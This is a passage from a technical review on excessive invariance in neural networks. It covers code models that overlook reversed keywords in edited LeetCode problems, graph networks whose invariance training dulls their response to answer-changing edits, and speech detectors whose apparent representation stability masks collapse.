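A narrow search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of balanced training on larger language models, though a wider one might. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) does examine whether such models make similar errors. Ismailov and Asanova gave 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode to six commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered the problem descriptions in up to ten steps and ran the models' code against the tests for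 the original problem.

In one set of edits, each step reversed a key word, for example by changing "max" to "min". In 46% of cases, the code still passed the original tests, so the models had probably ignored the change. The other 54% of answers failed those tests and were counted as having "reacted". This overstates the effect of the edits, because the models already failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The edits themselves account for roughly 39 to 46 points. On the other hand, a later swap can undo an earlier one, which makes the original solution correct again.

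Deleting text had little effect on the same models. With 90% of the words deleted, they still passed the original tests about 85% of the time, as long as the prompt kept the name of the function they had to write. On prompts with reversed words, replacing that name with a neutral word lowered the pass rate from 46% to 34%. This suggests that the models used the function name to identify a familiar problem and reproduced a known solution. If so, the cause differs from that in SAFER, where training on synonyms made BERT less responsive to antonyms. Versions of the models that reason step by step before answering were no better at detecting reversed words.

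Ismailov and Asanova recommend training that rewards a model for keeping its answer under harmless edits and changing it when the meaning changes. Balanced training has the same aim. They did not test any training method. Testing one on a model that writes code would need new test cases for each altered problem, so that a changed program counts as correct only if it solves the new task.

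## Graph networks tested with edits that change the answer

The experiments described so far relied on people, dictionaries or imperfect programs to determine whether an edit had changed the true label. For some problems about graphs (sets of vertices joined by edges), a mathematical proof can show whether it has. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses such proofs to find out what a network loses when it learns to ignore irrelevant additions to its input. The graphs are synthetic, and the main model is small by current standards, with 15 million parameters.

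### Three edits to a small graph

In this task, every edge has a weight, such as the cost of laying a cable between two towns. The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the vertices with the lowest total weight. The network labels each edge as inside or outside the tree. If all weights differ, the tree leaves out an edge exactly when that edge is the heaviest on some cycle (a closed loop of edges).

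Take four vertices with edges A–B (weight 2), B–C (3), A–C (7) and C–D (5). The only cycle is the triangle A–B–C. Its heaviest edge is A–C, so the tree consists of the other three edges. Three kinds of edit have different effects:

- **Bridge graft.** Add two vertices, X and Y, joined by an edge of weight 4, and connect them to the graph through the single edge D–X. No cycle can pass through a single connecting edge, so every old edge keeps its label.
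- **Two-edge attachment.** Connect the same X and Y through two edges, A–X (0.4) and D–Y (0.6). This creates the cycle A–X–Y–D–C–B–A, whose heaviest edge is C–D. That edge drops out of the tree.
- **In-base weight edit.** Attach nothing, but lower the weight of A–C from 7 to 1. B–C is now the heaviest edge of the triangle, so A–C enters the tree and B–C leaves it.

Dong and Qin prove that a bridge graft never changes an old label, a two-edge attachment changes at most one, and the weight edit changes exactly two. They drew two-edge attachments at random and used Kruskal's algorithm, a standard exact method, to keep only those that changed an old label. The oracle is therefore always correct, whereas people disagreed about the labels of some edited digits.

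A network that ignored everything attached to its input would be correct on every bridge graft, but it would make an invariance error on the two-edge attachment by keeping C–D in the tree.

### Training on harmless attachments

In the earlier *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate algorithms step by step and to form similar representations of inputs that lead to the same next step. On graphs larger than those in training, the score for Kruskal's algorithm rose from 91.18% to 96.01%. They evaluated the method by such scores and did not test it on additions that change the answer.

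Dong and Qin compared two architectures. The main one is the Generalized-Distance Transformer (GDT) from *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (Stoll, Müller and Morris, 2025). In the GDT, any part of the graph can influence any other within one layer. The other is a message-passing network of the same depth and width, in which information travels only between neighbours, one step per layer.

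Both trained on graphs with 16 vertices. Apart from ordinary training, each objective also used a bridge graft of every training graph:

- **Ordinary training** minimizes cross-entropy on the unedited graphs.
- **Augmentation with a KL penalty** minimizes cross-entropy on the original and the grafted graph. It adds λ times the KL divergence, taken in both directions, between the two sets of predictions for the old edges. With λ = 0 this is plain label-preserving augmentation.
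- **KL penalty only** uses the same penalty but no labels for the grafted graph.
- **Contrastive training** adapts the loss of Bevilacqua and colleagues. It brings the representation of each old edge closer to that of the same edge in the grafted graph than to those of other edges.

None of these objectives included a graph in which an old label had changed.

### Fewer unwanted changes, fewer necessary ones

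The table gives results for 16-vertex graphs with 16-vertex attachments, averaged over three training runs. "Unwanted changes" is the share of bridge grafts that changed the network's prediction for at least one old edge. "Response" is the share of answer-changing edits that changed its prediction for at least one edge whose true label changed. The last column is accuracy on unedited graphs, where 1 is perfect.

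| Network and training | λ | Unwanted changes | Response, two-edge attachment | Response, weight edit | F1, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT, ordinary | – | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 0.9984 |
| GDT, augmentation with KL | 0 | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% | 0.9987 |
| GDT, augmentation with KL | 1 | 0.74% | 72.6% | 99.6% | 0.9985 |
| GDT, augmentation with KL | 10 | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 0.9985 |
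| GDT, KL only | 1 | 0.84% | 73.9% | 99.6% | 0.9984 |
| GDT, KL only | 10 | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% | 0.9981 |
| GDT, contrastive | 1 | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% | 0.9982 |
| GDT, contrastive | 10 | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% | 0.9982 |
| Message passing, ordinary | – | 8.30% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 0.9909 |
| Message passing, augmentation with KL | 1 | 7.29% | 75.1% | 97.8% | 0.9913 |
| Message passing, augmentation with KL | 10 | 7.26% | 64.4% | 95.1% | 0.9795 |

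Every objective reduced the GDT's unwanted changes, from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. But the response to two-edge attachments fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. On graphs that the network had solved perfectly before the edit, augmentation with λ = 10 lowered the response from 97.8% to 68.9%, so the rate of invariance errors rose from 2.2% to 31.1%.

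The specially trained GDTs responded less often than the ordinary one, and the difference is far too consistent to be chance. All networks were tested on the same 1,000 two-edge attachments. In each comparison, the ordinary GDT responded in 179 to 354 cases where the specially trained one did not, and the reverse happened in 6 to 16.

If we count each unwanted change and each missing response as one error, the GDT trained with augmentation and λ = 10 makes fewer errors than the ordinary GDT only when fewer than about 8% of attachments change an old label.

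Every training label was correct, so wrong labels, the problem with adversarial training on images, can't be the explanation here. The networks were trained only on attachments that didn't change the label, so they could satisfy the objective by ignoring all attachments. Even plain augmentation, with no penalty on differing predictions, reduced response by about 21 points. Dong and Qin did not identify the mechanism inside the network.

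### Why the weight edit showed no loss

The response to the weight edit stayed at about 99.5% for every GDT. Among the graphs solved perfectly, the share on which the network both ignored the bridge graft and answered the weight edit correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9% with augmentation and λ = 10. If the researchers had used the weight edit as their only test of sensitivity, they would have concluded that training made the network more stable without making it less sensitive.

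The weight edit changes the answer without attaching anything to the graph, and training had only taught the network to ignore attached material. A test for excessive invariance therefore needs label-changing edits of the same kind as the edits used in training. For example, a network trained to ignore added vertices needs to be tested with added vertices that change the answer. This fits the side effect of SAFER's synonym training on MNLI, which appeared with antonyms but not with negations.

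Dong and Qin acknowledge that the two control edits differ in other ways too. The connecting edges in the two-edge attachments had weights between 0 and 1, while ordinary edges had weights up to 10. The researchers also selected these attachments because they changed a label, and built them on different graphs from the bridge grafts. The results show that the choice of control changed the conclusion, but they don't prove that attaching material caused the change. A cleaner control would match the connecting weights and use the same base graphs.

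On larger graphs, the harm from the invariance objectives was visible even without a special control. Networks trained on 16-vertex graphs and tested on 64-vertex graphs had an accuracy of at least 0.960 on unedited graphs with ordinary training, but only 0.761 to 0.942 with the invariance objectives. The objectives also reduced the response to both kinds of answer-changing edit. Even the ordinary GDT was unstable at this size. In a separate set of three runs, attaching 64 more vertices through a bridge changed at least one of its original predictions on 53.3% to 65.9% of the graphs it had solved perfectly. Leaving out the bridge made little difference, so the added material itself disturbed the network.

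### Recovering the response

Dong and Qin suggest training networks on answer-changing attachments to recover the lost response, but they did not test this, and they leave open whether the benefit would extend to other kinds of edit. Joshi and He's results on text give reason to doubt that it would, because training on one type of edit lowered accuracy on others. The experiment would take little labeling effort on graphs, because an algorithm can supply the labels, whereas Rauter and colleagues needed ten people to label each digit.

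Researchers have known how to make such edits for other problems since at least 2021. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, published that year, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues derived a way to add stops to a travelling salesman's route so that the new shortest route is known without solving the problem again. The only network they fine-tuned was for a different problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and they used edits that kept the answer the same.

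Dong and Qin did test a change in how the network runs. They split the graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any one vertex is removed, and ran the trained network on each block separately. In the four-vertex example, the triangle A–B–C is one block and the edge C–D is another. A bridge graft adds new blocks and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the old predictions can't change. A two-edge attachment merges everything on the new cycle into one block, so the network processes the old edges together with the new ones.

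With the ordinary GDT, this removed all unwanted changes, and the response to two-edge attachments went from 97.6% to 98.1%. A network can therefore ignore harmless attachments on this task and still respond to important ones. For the networks trained on bridge grafts, the method recovered only part of the lost response. With augmentation and λ = 10, the response rose from 68.9% to 73.4%. Most of the insensitivity seems to lie in the trained weights.

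The method works because whether an edge is in the spanning tree depends only on its block. It also worked for shortest paths, where only one number has to pass between neighbouring blocks, but it has no obvious counterpart for photographs or text.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, reduced a similar error by giving the network more information. Their networks assign each vertex to one of two classes using its features and its neighbours. The researchers generated the graphs from known probabilities, so they could compute the most likely class after every edit and use it as the oracle. If a prediction stays the same through ten added edges but the most likely class changes after seven, 30% of the measured robustness is excessive invariance. In one setting, this share was 30.3% for a standard graph network. Adding label propagation, which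 spreads the known labels of training vertices along the edges, lowered it to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

### Representations that only shrank

Dong and Qin counted changed predictions. Researchers often instead measure how far an edit moves the network's internal representation, but a small movement can be misleading. Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Collapse, Not Invariance* for detectors that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. Their main detector turns each recording into 160 numbers, from which a final layer computes the scores. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with seven variants, most of which try to make these numbers more stable under added noise, filtering or pitch shifts.

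The displacement A is the average distance between the representations of a clean recording and its altered version. The spread S is the average distance between the representations of different recordings. The normalized measure is R = A/S.

Suppose the representation z is a single number, and two recordings have the values 2 and 12. Adding noise moves them to 4 and 14, so A = 2, S = 10 and R = 0.2. If the final layer computes z − 7, the clean recordings score −5 and 5. Dividing every representation by 10 and changing the final layer to 10z − 7 leaves every score the same. The clean values become 0.2 and 1.2, and the noisy ones become 0.4 and 1.4. A falls from 2 to 0.2, so the network looks ten times as stable, but S falls from 10 to 1, so R is still 0.2. A network that was really more stable might move the original values only to 2.5 and 12.5, which gives R = 0.05.

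Something similar happened with cosine consistency, a loss that pulls together the representations of two altered versions of a recording. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Displacement A | Spread S | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.81 | 5.10 | 0.55 |
| Cosine consistency | 1.72 | 2.94 | 0.58 |

Displacement fell by 39%, but the space shrank by 42%, so relative stability did not improve. None of the variants had a clearly lower R than cross-entropy in every run. Three runs per method are too few to rule out small improvements, and the researchers did not tune the weights of the added losses.

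R can also miss a collapse. In four of the 24 runs, the detector collapsed and gave nearly the same representation to every recording. Displacement ranked these runs as the most stable, and R looked normal because A and S had shrunk together. The spread did show the collapse, at 0.17 or less in these runs and at least 1.85 in the others. Because a working network can also have a small spread, Lysikova and colleagues checked how well the representations separated the two classes, using measures that don't depend on scale. The collapsed runs scored below all the others.

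*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) makes a similar correction by comparing the separation between classes with the variance that augmentation causes. Some collapse is unavoidable in an exactly invariant network. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) points out that when the permitted changes can turn two different inputs into the same one, the network has to give both the same representation.

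A claim that a training method made representations more stable needs a distance scaled by the spread between different inputs, along with a check for collapse. These are not enough to detect excessive invariance, because the spread doesn't measure how far label-changing edits move a representation. Suppose a harmless edit moves a representation by 2, a label-changing edit moves it by 1, and different inputs are 10 apart on average. The scaled distance R is 2/10 = 0.2, which looks stable, although the label-changing edit moves the representation only half as far as the harmless one. Dividing the harmless edit's distance by the label-changing edit's distance gives 2, which exposes the problem. This ratio still depends on choosing label-changing edits of the kind that the training covered.
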